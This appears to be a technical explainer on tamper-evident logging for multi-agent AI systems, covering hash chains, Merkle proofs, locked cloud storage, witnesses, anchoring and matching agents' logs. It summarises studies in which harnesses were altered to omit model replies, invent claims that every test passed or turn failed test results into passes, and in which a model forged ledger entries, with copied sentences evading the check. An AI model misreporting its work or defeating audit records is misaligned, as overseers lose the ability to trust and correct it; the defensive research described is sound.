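
An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. For record 3, it consists of the three hashes marked with asterisks. The auditor hashes record 3 to get h3 and combines it with h4 to get h3-4. The auditor then combines h1-2 with h3-4 to get h1-4, and h1-4 with h5-8 to get a root. If this root matches the one the auditor already had, record 3 was in the log when the recorder computed that root.

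Doubling the number of records in a Merkle tree adds only one hash to the proof. With a million records, the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach tested a log of 80 million events, which they made by replaying 4 million real server events 20 times. Their proofs for randomly chosen events averaged 3,100 bytes, while a hash chain would have needed about 800 megabytes.

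The best-known use of Merkle trees for logging is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Anyone can search the logs for certificates that an authority should not have issued. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies a tree that is essentially Crosby and Wallach's but handles incomplete trees differently. Before hashing, the log puts a byte with value 0 in front of each record and a byte with value 1 in front of each pair of hashes. Without these prefixes, someone could join h1 and h2 and pass off the resulting 64 bytes as a record, because their hash would be h1-2, which is already in the tree.

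An inclusion proof contains only hashes, so the firm can prove to a partner that it logged a particular delegation without showing any other record. The Flight Recorder also encrypts the content of each event with a separate key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can't derive the others. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that this restriction holds only while the audit is cooperative, because a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could derive every event key in it.

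An auditor may also want to know whether a list of records is complete. Crosby and Wallach extend the tree so that each hash comes with a summary of the records below it, such as the largest payment among them. An auditor who asks for all payments over 500 euros gets the matching records and a proof that the omitted parts of the tree contain no others. The proof covers only payments that reached the log, and it holds only if the recorder summarised them correctly.

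### Consistency proofs

An inclusion proof shows only that one record is in the log with a given root. To check that the operator didn't change older records while adding new ones, an auditor who kept an earlier root can ask for a consistency proof, which shows that the new log begins with the entire old log, unchanged.

In the simplest case, an auditor kept the root, h1-4, when the log had four records. The log now has eight records, and the proof is the single hash h5-8. The auditor combines h1-4 with h5-8 and checks that the result matches the new root.

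If the auditor kept the root after only three records, the proof needs four hashes: h3, h4, h1-2 and h5-8. The auditor hashes h1-2 and h3 together to recompute the old root, then uses all four hashes to compute the new one. Both calculations use the same h1-2. If an employee has changed record 2 in the meantime, the operator can't supply an h1-2 that works for both, because the original value leads only to the old root and the changed value only to the new one.

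Under Laurie and colleagues' specification, a consistency proof has at most one more hash than the longest inclusion proof. For a million records, the limit is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

These proofs are useful only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach stress that an operator who knows nobody will check a particular head can freely change the records it covers. They suggest auditors could save effort by checking a random selection of heads. Suppose an auditor checks one head in ten, and each act of tampering affects one head. An operator who tampers 20 times has an 88% chance of being caught at least once, but one who tampers once has only a 10% chance. Random checks may therefore suit routine traffic, but a firm should check every head that covers a payment.

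A dishonest operator can also show different logs to different auditors. Each log would produce valid proofs, so the auditors would discover the problem only by comparing roots. The Certificate Transparency specification does not include such a comparison, so Laurie and colleagues conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

### Testing the Agent Flight Recorder

The Agent Flight Recorder links individual events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 100 events. It then hashes each tree's root together with the result for the previous batch, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. The full version also publishes each batch's result on a public blockchain.

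Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five configurations, each adding one layer to the one before. They edited, deleted or reordered events at ten positions, including the last two, in a log of 10,000 simulated events. They also tested forks, in which two versions of a log share a beginning and then differ. The table shows how often each configuration detected the tampering, along with its overhead per event.

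| Configuration | Edit | Delete | Reorder | Fork | Median time | Storage |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Plain JSON log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes |
| Structured fields | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 µs | 476 bytes |
| With hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes |
| With Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes |
| With published roots | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes |

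The hash chain missed edits and deletions of the last event in the log, one of the ten positions tested, because no later event contained its hash. The Merkle trees caught these changes because the recorder had already committed the last event's hash to a batch. Only the published roots exposed forks, since both versions of a forked log are valid chains. Of the four attacks, a fork is the closest to rewriting the whole log, so the zero detection rates for forks matter more than the perfect rates for other attacks. None of the configurations raised a false alarm.

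According to the detailed results, the full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, which is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than a plain JSON log. The abstract describes the totals as what the system "adds". Agents often wait seconds for a model's output, so either time is negligible. About one event in a hundred takes much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder has to finish a batch and sign it for publication. The researchers say a production system would send the signed root in the background.

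Signing adds a lot of computation in other designs too. It took 83% of the processing time in Crosby and Wallach's prototype, and Sharif estimates 1 to 2 milliseconds for each signed record. Signing once per batch avoids most of this computation, but the newest records stay unsigned until their batch is signed.

The detection rates mainly show that the software works as designed. If the verifier has a trustworthy hash to compare against, the rate should be 100%. The researchers chose the attacks themselves and ran the tamper tests once, on generated data. Nobody tried to defeat the system by studying how it works, stealing its keys or interfering with the verifier.

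The tests also never covered an unfinished batch, because the log's 10,000 events divided evenly into batches of 100. If the log had stopped at 10,050 events, only the hash chain would have protected the last 50, and an edit to the final event would probably have gone unnoticed. At one event per second, up to 100 seconds of activity can be protected only by the hash chain. For the payments agent, a firm could close the batch after every payment.

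The absence of false alarms is also only partly reassuring, because the test logs never changed format. PyPI's page for *waxseal*, another logging package, mentions a production system whose developers added fields to the hash calculation without recording a version number. Every older record then failed verification, although nobody had tampered with them. Crashes and damaged disks can also break a chain. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate, and finding the cause will require software versions and crash reports.

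### When many agents write at once

In a hash chain, every new record needs the head left by the previous one. If the planner and the coder both read head 411 and each add a record, the chain splits into two branches. Sharif's format forbids such branches within a session. Simultaneous writes can also lose records, as they did in the system that *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* measured. There are two main ways to avoid these problems.

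One option is to send every record through a single writer, as the Flight Recorder does. This gives the firm one log, one head to protect and one order of events. At the Flight Recorder's median speed, the writer could handle about 20,000 records a second, or about 2,900 if it had to stop for 30 milliseconds to sign each batch of 100. Even at the lower rate, a lead agent and its 50 subagents would have to average more than 50 records a second each to overload it.

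The greater drawback is that the whole log depends on one component, the writer. If it fails, the firm must either stop its agents or let them work without a record. An intruder who takes over the writer controls every agent's later entries. The arrangement also works poorly between companies, since each would have to trust the other's writer or pay for an independent one.

The alternative is to give each agent its own chain and connect the chains with cross-references. Under Schneier and Kelsey's procedure, the planner would note in its log that it is contacting the coder and send the coder its current head. The coder would copy that head into its own log and reply with its own head, which the planner would also copy. If someone later rewrote the planner's earlier records, the planner's new head would no longer match the copy in the coder's log. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite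 the coder's log from that point as well, and then the log of any agent that had since received the coder's head.

This arrangement lets agents write at the same time, and one recorder's failure doesn't stop the others. But each exchange of heads adds three log entries and two messages. Agents could avoid the extra messages by attaching a 32-byte head to the requests and replies they send anyway. Auditors also have to collect and check every chain, and the cross-references give them only a partial order of events.

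Cross-references protect a chain only up to the last head that another agent copied. If the payments agent contacts the planner once a day, someone could rewrite almost a day of its records without contradicting the planner's log. A short-lived subagent's entire log could also disappear, leaving perhaps only a reference in the log of the agent that started it. If one firm stores all the chains, it can rewrite them all together. Cross-references therefore give much stronger protection when the planner and the coder belong to different companies, because neither company can change the copy of its head in the other's log.

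A firm can also combine the two approaches. Each agent keeps its own chain, and a collector gathers the latest heads every minute or so and builds a Merkle tree over them, which gives the firm one root to store elsewhere. With 51 agents, proving that a particular agent's head was in the tree takes at most six hashes. The collector handles one head per agent each minute instead of every record, so it is unlikely to become a bottleneck. It should also raise an alert when a head doesn't arrive, because that agent's newest records are then unprotected.

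## Write-once storage, outside witnesses and anchoring

A hash can reveal that someone deleted a record, but nobody can recover the record from the hash. If an intruder wipes the payments agent's log, a partner that kept the latest head can show that the log existed, but not which payments it contained. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this as a limitation of their recorder. A firm therefore needs storage that preserves the records and an outside party that keeps the heads.

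### Write-once storage in the cloud

Write-once storage blocks changes and deletions until a set date. The large cloud providers offer it partly to help banks and brokers comply with record-keeping rules.

*Locking objects with Object Lock*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes two modes for protecting stored files. In governance mode, most users can't delete a file before its retention period ends, but users with a special permission can override the lock. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the file or shorten the period, not even the account's root user. The AWS web console requests the governance override by default, so an administrator with the permission can delete a protected log there without an extra step. Compliance mode is therefore safer for audit logs, but a firm should first test its settings in governance mode, because it can't shorten an overlong retention period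 once compliance mode is on.

The other two large providers work similarly. Google Cloud's *Bucket Lock* sets one retention period for a whole bucket (a container for files), and locking that period is irreversible. On Azure, a new policy starts unlocked for testing, and Microsoft recommends locking it within about 24 hours. Even locked storage can lose records before the retention period ends.

| Locked storage | What no administrator can do | What could still remove records early |
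| :- | :- | :- |
| AWS, compliance mode | Delete or overwrite a protected version, or shorten its retention period | Deletion of the whole AWS account |
| Google Cloud, locked bucket | Remove or shorten the policy, or delete the bucket before every file's period ends | Deletion of the whole project, after a project owner lifts an automatic block on deleting it |
| Azure, locked policy | Delete the policy or shorten its retention period | An unpaid bill, after which the customer's contract determines how long Microsoft keeps the data |

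Azure is stricter about deleting accounts. Microsoft blocks the deletion of any storage account that has a locked time-based policy.

A legal hold protects a file until someone removes the hold, which is useful when an investigation may outlast the retention period. After an incident, the five-role firm could place a hold on the affected agents' logs. But on AWS, anyone with permission to manage legal holds can remove one, so a hold should supplement a compliance-mode retention period rather than replace it.

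### What remains possible for someone inside

The lock protects a file only after it reaches storage. Someone who controls the recorder can write false entries or leave entries out, and the storage will preserve the resulting log.

They may also be able to shorten the lock. On AWS, a retention period set on an individual file overrides the bucket's default. A compromised recorder could therefore upload its log with a one-day period, even if the default is seven years. The firm can prevent this with a bucket rule that sets a minimum period.

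Hiding a locked file is easier than deleting it. AWS lets users upload a new version under the same name, and anyone who opens the file by name then gets the new version. An ordinary delete request adds a marker that makes the file look deleted. The locked version still exists in both cases, but an auditor has to list all versions to find it. On Google Cloud, a file's editable metadata isn't locked, so a firm shouldn't store heads or record counts there.

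Logging can also be switched off. CloudTrail is AWS's service for recording actions in an account, such as changes to storage settings. According to AWS's *Security OU*, part of its security architecture guide, users with full access to CloudTrail can disable or reconfigure it. If someone stops and restarts CloudTrail, the next file of log hashes has no link to the previous one, according to *CloudTrail digest file structure*. An auditor can see this break but can't recover what happened in between.

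AWS recommends a separate account just for logs, to limit what one person can do. In the five-role firm, the agents' account could add files to the log account but not delete them or change the log account's settings, and different people would administer the two accounts. An intruder who took over the agents' account could then send false records but not delete old ones.

The recorder may need changes too. Microsoft says that software that creates a file and then adds to it will fail under an active policy, unless the customer allows protected appends. A simple solution is to write each finished batch of records as a new file.

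The firm's separate log account makes little difference to a partner company, because the firm owns both accounts. Brömme makes the same point about any append-only log that the operator runs itself.

### How a witness checks a log

A witness is a party outside the operator's control that stores log heads and checks that each extends the last. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), another individual draft submitted to the IETF, gives the most precise description. At regular intervals, the operator sends the witness a consistency proof and a signed checkpoint, which contains the number of records, the log head, and the same two values from the previous checkpoint.

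The witness compares the previous number and head with the ones it last accepted, and uses the proof to check that the new log begins with the whole old log. If either check fails, the witness must refuse the checkpoint and treat the failure as evidence that someone altered the log. A firm that restores its log from an old backup after a crash would probably fail the check too, and the refusal would correctly show that records the witness had already counted are missing.

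The operator must also declare the longest interval between checkpoints. Otherwise, an operator that wanted time to rewrite its log could stop sending checkpoints and later claim there had been little activity to record. If the declared interval is ten minutes, a longer gap is itself a reason to investigate.

Because the witness never receives the records, it can see only how large the log is and how often it grows. It can't restore a lost log or check whether an entry is true. An intruder who steals the operator's signing key can sign new checkpoints but can't get the witness to accept one for a log whose past entries were changed.

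### A small example with halo-record

Halo-record, the open-source package from the previous section, includes a simple witness. One command stores the number of records and the head in a witness file, and another compares the log with that file.

Suppose a vendor's log contains 40 records on Monday evening and 65 on Wednesday evening, and a customer's witness stores the count and head both times. The vendor then deletes 12 records from Tuesday and recomputes the chain. The new log is internally consistent, but it contains 53 records instead of the 65 the witness counted. If the vendor adds 12 invented records to restore the count, the head no longer matches the one the witness stored on Wednesday.

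The check can only reveal the removal of records that the witness had already counted. It can't detect records that the vendor never wrote, so PyPI's *halo-record* page is too generous in calling the result a "completeness verdict". The witness also receives no consistency proof, so someone with the full log has to check that Wednesday's head extends Monday's.

A vendor can run this witness on its own machine, but a customer would have no reason to trust it. Mih calls a witness run by the log's operator a "replica". Help Net Security reports that Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, plans to fund the project by running a hosted witness. He says halo-record's current users are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

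### Two auditors, two histories

A witness is most useful against an operator that shows different logs to different people. Suppose the five-role firm's log has 400 records, and two witnesses have accepted its head. The firm then writes two versions of what happened next. In version A, which has 410 records, the planner tells the payments agent to pay a supplier 100 euros. In version B, which has 412 records, the payment is 900 euros. The firm shows version A to the supplier's auditor and version B to its bank's auditor.

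Both versions extend the first 400 records, so what the auditors can discover depends on what the firm sends to the witnesses.

| What the firm sends | Witness 1 | Witness 2 | How the auditors can find out |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Version A, then version B, to witness 1 | Accepts A, refuses B | Receives nothing | The bank's auditor asks for a witness's signature on B, and the firm has none |
| Version A to both witnesses | Accepts A | Accepts A | The bank's auditor finds that neither witness has signed B |
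| Version A to witness 1 and version B to witness 2 | Accepts A | Accepts B | The auditors compare the heads that the two witnesses hold |

The last case is the most dangerous because each auditor has a head with a genuine witness signature. Two different heads don't prove fraud, since witness 1 might be two records behind. The auditors should therefore ask the firm for a consistency proof from the head at 410 records to the head at 412. An honest firm could produce this in moments, but this firm can't because version B doesn't begin with version A. The firm's signatures on the two heads then prove that it maintained two histories, though not which payment took place.

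Auditors don't need to compare heads if they require several witnesses to sign each one. If a head needs signatures from *N* of *M* witnesses, two conflicting heads need 2*N* signatures, so at least 2*N* − *M* witnesses must break the rules by signing both. That is at least one witness if two of three must sign, and at least five if 10 of 15 must sign.

Such networks already exist for other kinds of logs. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, that custodians run to check public logs, including logs of software packages and firmware. All 15 come from one team, TrustFabric, and transparency.dev wants more independent organisations to join. Two companies whose agents work together could get useful protection from two witnesses, one chosen by each company.

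Even many witnesses can't show that a firm has only one log, because the firm could register a second log under another name and its witnesses would accept that one too. A contract between the companies should therefore specify which log is authoritative.

### Five ways to anchor a log

Anchoring means publishing a head where the operator can't change it later. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare four methods with not anchoring at all.

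| Method | Whom or what one must trust | Cost per event | Prior agreement needed | Who can verify |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No anchor | The operator | None | Not applicable | The operator |
| Signed digest | The holder of the signing key | Negligible | On whose key counts | Anyone with the public key |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Low | On which log to use | Anyone with the proof |
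| Timestamping authority | The authority | Low | On which authority to use | Anyone with its certificate |
| Public blockchain | The blockchain's continued operation | Medium | None | Anyone with the record and its proof |

A signed digest is a signed list of hashes. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains that every hour AWS creates a digest of the last hour's CloudTrail log files, signs it with its own key, and includes the previous digest's signature. Customers can't forge a digest because AWS holds the key, but Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that this doesn't help in a dispute with AWS itself. If the five-role firm signed its own digests, a partner would be protected only if it had received them before the dispute.

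A transparency log is a public, append-only log that someone else runs, like those for website certificates. The firm submits the head of its own log and gets back a proof that the head is in the transparency log. Users can avoid trusting the transparency log's operator only if they perform all the checks. According to transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, people often perform only some of them and assume they have verified the log. An individual draft submitted to the IETF in August 2026 would apply this approach, with independent witnesses, to the logs of individual agents.

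A timestamping authority receives a hash and returns a signed statement of the time. The service is cheap and well established, but it offers little protection against split histories, because the firm could get valid timestamps for two versions of its log and show each auditor only one. A transparency log or a blockchain would at least expose both log heads to anyone who searched for them.

A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single company can rewrite it. If a firm using the Agent Flight Recorder publishes two hashes there for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

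All these methods show only that a record existed by a certain time. Brömme stresses that a blockchain timestamp gives the time the hash was included, which may be well after the event. A message anchored at 15:00 could have been written a minute earlier or a week earlier.

### Cost and the period an intruder can rewrite

The operator, or an intruder who takes over the recorder, can rewrite everything recorded since the last anchor. Anchoring more often leaves less to rewrite but costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much computation 100 anchors used on a test blockchain. From this they estimated the cost of anchoring 100,000 events on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and on a second-layer blockchain, which processes transactions more cheaply and settles them on Ethereum in batches.

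| Events per anchor | Period open to rewriting, at one event per second | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a second layer |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | About 8 minutes | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

The researchers' main cost estimate is $2.30 per 100,000 events, with one anchor for every 100 events. They measured the computation but assumed the prices, including $2,500 for one unit of Ethereum's currency. Real fees will differ, but even a tenfold increase would raise the cost to only $23. On Ethereum itself, the cost would be hard to justify for most agents. The researchers write that the $2.30 setting makes it practical to anchor more than once a minute, but their table lists 100 seconds between anchors at that price and $4.59 for 50 seconds.

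The assumption of one event per second matters more than the price. An agent that acts once a minute would take 100 minutes to fill a batch of 100, and its latest records could be rewritten until then. A firm should therefore anchor after a fixed number of events or a fixed time, whichever comes first. Brömme suggests anchoring high-impact events individually and routine messages in periodic batches.

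The true period is also somewhat longer than the interval between anchors. Mih adds the time a witness takes to respond, and a congested or unavailable blockchain can delay an anchor. An operator might also delay one deliberately, so someone outside the firm needs to watch for late anchors.

### When a public blockchain is worth using

Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a public blockchain only for some disputes between organisations. They consider hash chains with write-once storage sufficient for internal audit. They think a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when two organisations have already agreed on an auditor. Their caution is notable because two of the three researchers work at an institute for cryptoeconomics.

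One argument for using a blockchain applies to organisations that never agreed on a neutral party. Once a delegated task has gone wrong, it's too late to choose a timestamping authority for records that already exist. If both sides had been anchoring their records on a public blockchain, a third party could check the records against it.

But each firm first has to announce which blockchain account belongs to it. Otherwise, it could anchor two histories from two accounts and later choose between them. The firms also have to agree on how to hand over the records, because a 32-byte hash is useless without the record. If two companies settle these points in a contract, they could probably name two witnesses in it as well.

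The researchers didn't test signed digests or timestamps against their blockchain, so their comparison of the five methods rests on reasoning, not measurements. Write-once storage and a witness chosen by each partner seem like the better starting point for most firms whose agents work with known partners. A public blockchain makes more sense for agents that deal with strangers.

### Permanent logs and the duty to erase

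A customer may ask a firm to erase a message that one of the firm's agents logged. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, the firm often has to comply. But if the message is in write-once storage with a seven-year lock, nobody can delete it until the lock expires.

The usual solution is to encrypt each message and destroy the key when the message must be deleted. The chain remains valid because it covers only the message's hash. The Flight Recorder's separate key for each event looks well suited to this.

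The way the recorder creates its keys makes erasure harder, though. It uses a standard function, HKDF, to derive a key for each batch from one master secret, and then a key for each event from the batch key:

batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch number)

event key = HKDF(batch key, event number)

Because the same inputs always produce the same key, anyone with the batch key can derive an event's key again after the firm deletes it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the firm to destroy or re-encrypt the batch's key material. But by the same logic, anyone with the master secret can derive the batch key again. To erase one message, the firm would have to destroy the master secret too, after saving the keys for every message it wanted to keep.

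A simpler design would generate a random key for each event and keep the keys in an ordinary database. Deleting one key would make only one message unreadable. For 100,000 events, 32-byte keys would take 3.2 megabytes. One key per customer would make erasure requests easier, but an auditor who needed one message could then read everything about that customer.

Either way, an intruder who deletes the key database makes every message unreadable, even though the encrypted messages are safe in write-once storage. So the firm needs backups of its keys, and it must delete the right key from each backup when a customer asks for erasure. It can't take back keys or messages that an auditor has already copied.

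Cloud storage can also prevent the firm from destroying a key. Google Cloud doesn't let customers destroy a key in its key-management service while that key encrypts files in a locked bucket that are still within their retention period. To be able to destroy a key sooner, the firm would have to encrypt messages before uploading them, using keys that it manages separately.

Destroying a key also leaves the record's unencrypted fields in place. An entry showing that the payments agent sent a refund to a named customer at 14:02 may still be personal data after the message becomes unreadable. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, how easily someone could link the remaining fields to a person, and the firm's retention policy. It's safer to keep names and customer numbers out of the permanent record, and to give the separate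 store for message contents a shorter lock or none.

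## Omissions and false entries that a sealed log cannot show

Hash chains, write-once storage and outside witnesses can't correct a log that was incomplete or false when the harness wrote it. Dai and colleagues studied how often records have these faults, whether readers notice them, and what else could reveal them.

### Records with a single writer

An audit of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI, found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen kept nothing suitable. The other three kept an append-only log, but only the harness wrote to it, even in the one framework that added a checksum. A language model made these judgments from the source code and had to quote the relevant lines. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen, and people rechecked only the disputed one. The audit left out Claude Code because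 its source code isn't public.

The researchers then modified aider, a coding harness, to write false records, and added a hash chain over those records. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, which claimed that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because the records were already false when aider hashed them.

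Another harness, SWE-agent, lost entries without any modification. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and requests a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with the model GPT-5.5, the record lacked at least one tool call. Of 412 calls, 37 were missing. Of these, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 had an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and two had no clear explanation.

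SWE-agent didn't carry out the calls it refused, so these gaps mostly hide attempts. An investigator would still want to know if the researcher agent tried to contact the payments agent and the harness refused. The problem also depends on the model. By a slightly stricter count, 15 of SWE-agent's 28 records were misleading with GPT-5.5, but only 4 of 28 with Claude Sonnet 5. Across all five harnesses in the study, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader.

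### What readers notice

To test readers, the researchers copied 115 records and altered one place in each copy by removing, changing or inventing a message, tool call or result. They refined the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5 could not reliably tell the altered copy from the original when it saw them side by side. Three models and a panel of 20 people then judged single versions without seeing the other version.

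| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean records. Even Claude's rate of 5% of clean records flagged would be a problem in practice. If one record in a hundred were altered, only about one in twelve of the records Claude flagged would be altered.

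The models noticed omissions less often than inventions. Claude noticed 39% of omissions and 66% of invented entries, while DeepSeek noticed 22% and 80%. Records from the modified aider gave a similar result. Asked directly whether each record was faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Both models caught the invented paragraph more often, Claude in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11.

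The models were much better at diagnosing software faults, correctly naming the fault from the records in 74% to 91% of runs. A firm can use a model to work out what went wrong, but shouldn't rely on it to judge whether the log is genuine. The models also overestimated the strength of their evidence. Gemini claimed that 96% of the passages it cited rested on more than the agent's own words, when only 41% did.

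### A second writer outside the harness

A second writer is a recorder outside the harness that keeps its own account of the same events. Dai and colleagues put theirs at two points a harness has to use. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and reply. The recorder also sits between the harness and its environment, where it logs every process that starts, its exit code (a number that shows whether it succeeded) and every changed file. These entries go into a ledger the harness can't change.

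A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record. If a message appears only in the ledger, the harness omitted it, and if a message appears only in the record, someone invented or altered it. The researchers ran this comparison on several sets of records.

| Records | False entries and omissions found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Runs in which aider wrote falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
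| Held-out records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named beforehand |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on two more harnesses, under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The exemptions cover text that a harness can legitimately record without sending it to the model, such as the result of the last tool call. The researchers wrote some exemptions after reading the held-out records, so the count of one false alarm on those records is too favorable. The result of 64 out of 66 is more convincing because they fixed every rule before the runs began. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, they also compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different run, and the program flagged every one.

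The zeros refer only to false reports of invented or altered entries. The search for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 clean records, all from SWE-agent and all with real gaps. In the last group, it flagged 6 clean records because a harness called cline had shortened long files. An auditor would have to investigate those mismatches too. The 52 finds in that group include five omissions that the planned scoring script missed. The researchers found them after correcting how the script read one harness's database.

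The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger, and asked it to invent entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but under the original rules all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded. A stricter version let each ledger entry support only one entry in the record, except for repeated messages. In the first round, 12 of the 16 copies still got through. The researchers then limited the exception to tool outputs, which caught all 50 attempts in the second round but also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean cline records. Copying would be a serious weakness with agent messages, which are often short and repetitive. A harness could copy a genuine "approved" from the reviewer and attach it to different code.

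A harness can also give the model false results. In 11 runs, a modified harness changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The proxy logged the false result because that was what the harness sent to the model. The exit code still showed the failure, and the check flagged all 11 cases and none of the 14 honest runs.

The second writer protects against the harness, but the operator could rewrite both accounts. The model provider's copies can be used to check the operator. For the first three harnesses tested, the provider had stored all 708 model calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the other two, it returned only 426 of 584 calls, so a firm shouldn't assume that its provider keeps everything.

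The proxy added about a millisecond to each call. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the harness's records, mostly because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the recorder saved each version. The researchers calculate that the ledger needs only 1.08 times as much space as those records.

All the tests used single coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes, with one operator. None involved agents messaging each other. A message from another agent would often reach the model in a prompt that the harness writes, and the check does not cover those prompts. The ledger could therefore show that the coder's model received the sentence "the planner wants this deployed today", but not that the planner sent it. Checking that requires a record from the planner's side.

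### Matching the sender's log with the receiver's

When one agent messages another, the sender's log and the receiver's log should contain two accounts of the same exchange. An auditor can compare them in five steps:

1. Collect the entries for one agent pair over a set period. Include a few extra minutes of the receiver's log, so that a message still in transit doesn't look lost.
2. Match entries that have the same message ID.
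3. Compare the content hashes of each matched pair.
4. Match the remaining entries by content hash and approximate time, and use each entry only once. If the planner sent "run the tests again" twice, the coder's log needs two such entries.
5. List everything still unmatched in either log.

Suppose the planner sends payment instructions to the payments agent, and the two logs contain these entries.

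| Message ID | Planner's log | Payments agent's log | Result |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 71 | Pay supplier A 100 euros | Pay supplier A 100 euros | Match |
| 72 | Pay supplier B 250 euros | Pay supplier B 950 euros | Contents differ |
| 73 | Pay supplier C 80 euros | No entry | Only in the sender's log |
| 74 | No entry | Pay supplier D 400 euros | Only in the receiver's log |

Each kind of mismatch can have an innocent cause. A broker may have reformatted message 72, although that wouldn't explain a different amount. Message 73 may have been lost in transit, or the payments agent may have crashed before logging it. The planner's harness may have dropped message 74 from its log, as SWE-agent dropped tool calls. But message 74 could also have come from an impostor, so the firm should investigate it first, along with the extra 700 euros in message 72.

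The comparison shows that the logs disagree but not which one is wrong. The broker's log could show what the planner sent, and the bank statement could show what the payments agent paid. If those records are missing too, the auditor should leave the question open. In Zhao's worked example, an email needed approval, but the agent's entry has no ID linking it to other records and the approval log for that hour is lost, so Zhao calls the case undecidable. One proven violation refutes a claim that every email had approval, but confirming the claim requires evidence that the records cover every email.

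Signatures make such disputes easier to settle. If the planner signs each message, the payments agent can't invent message 74 or change the amount in message 72 without the planner's key. If the payments agent signs a receipt for message 73, it can't later deny receiving it. The planner should treat a missing receipt as a warning, since the payments agent could refuse to send one.

Neither A2A nor MCP gives a receiver an independent way to check a statement about what the sender did, as *PCM* (2026) points out, so firms have to add this protection themselves. *PCM* proposes a protocol for messages with proofs attached.

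Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that whoever receives an agent's request signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the response, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. The owner can then check the agent's activity without trusting its operator. But if the agent never contacts a service, there is no receipt, and a service that colludes with the operator can sign a false one. Figuera concedes that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

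A receipt should specify exactly what the receiver accepted. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) ties each receipt to one message, one logged occurrence, one receiver and the receiver's admission policy. In tests with synthetic messages, the verifier rejected all 700 receipts that had valid signatures but the wrong details. The tests also illustrate that a message's presence in a log doesn't show that the receiver accepted it.

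*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, treats a participant's signature as a commitment that the record is accurate, not as proof that the action happened.

### When both accounts are compromised

Matching the two logs works only if they are independent. If one harness runs both the planner and the payments agent, it may write both logs, and they will agree even when they are wrong. An intruder who controls a machine hosting both agents can also write matching false entries in both logs. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) records messages between components through channels that the agents can't manipulate. This protects the evidence from the agents, but not from whoever controls the test framework that records it.

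Two compromised agents could also communicate through a shared file and log nothing. Comparing their logs would then reveal no mismatch, because neither log would contain an entry for the exchange. Zhao considers it impossible, even with an independent record, to prove that no action bypassed every recorded path.

If one firm runs both agents, it should compare their logs with a broker's log on another machine that different people administer. The model provider's copies could also help, though nobody appears to have tested using them this way. The planner's model outputs the instruction and the receiving agent's model later takes it as input, so a provider that serves both agents may have copies of both ends of the exchange. When the agents belong to different companies, each company's log already provides a check on the other's, unless the companies collude.

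### Gaps in sequence numbers

Sequence numbers can reveal a missing message without access to the other side's log. The planner includes a number in each message to the payments agent, counting up from 1. If the payments agent's log contains messages 1, 2 and 4, message 3 is missing.

Each pair of agents needs its own series of message numbers. If the planner used a single series for all receivers, the payments agent might normally see 1, 5 and 9, and couldn't tell whether the missing numbers belonged to messages for other agents.

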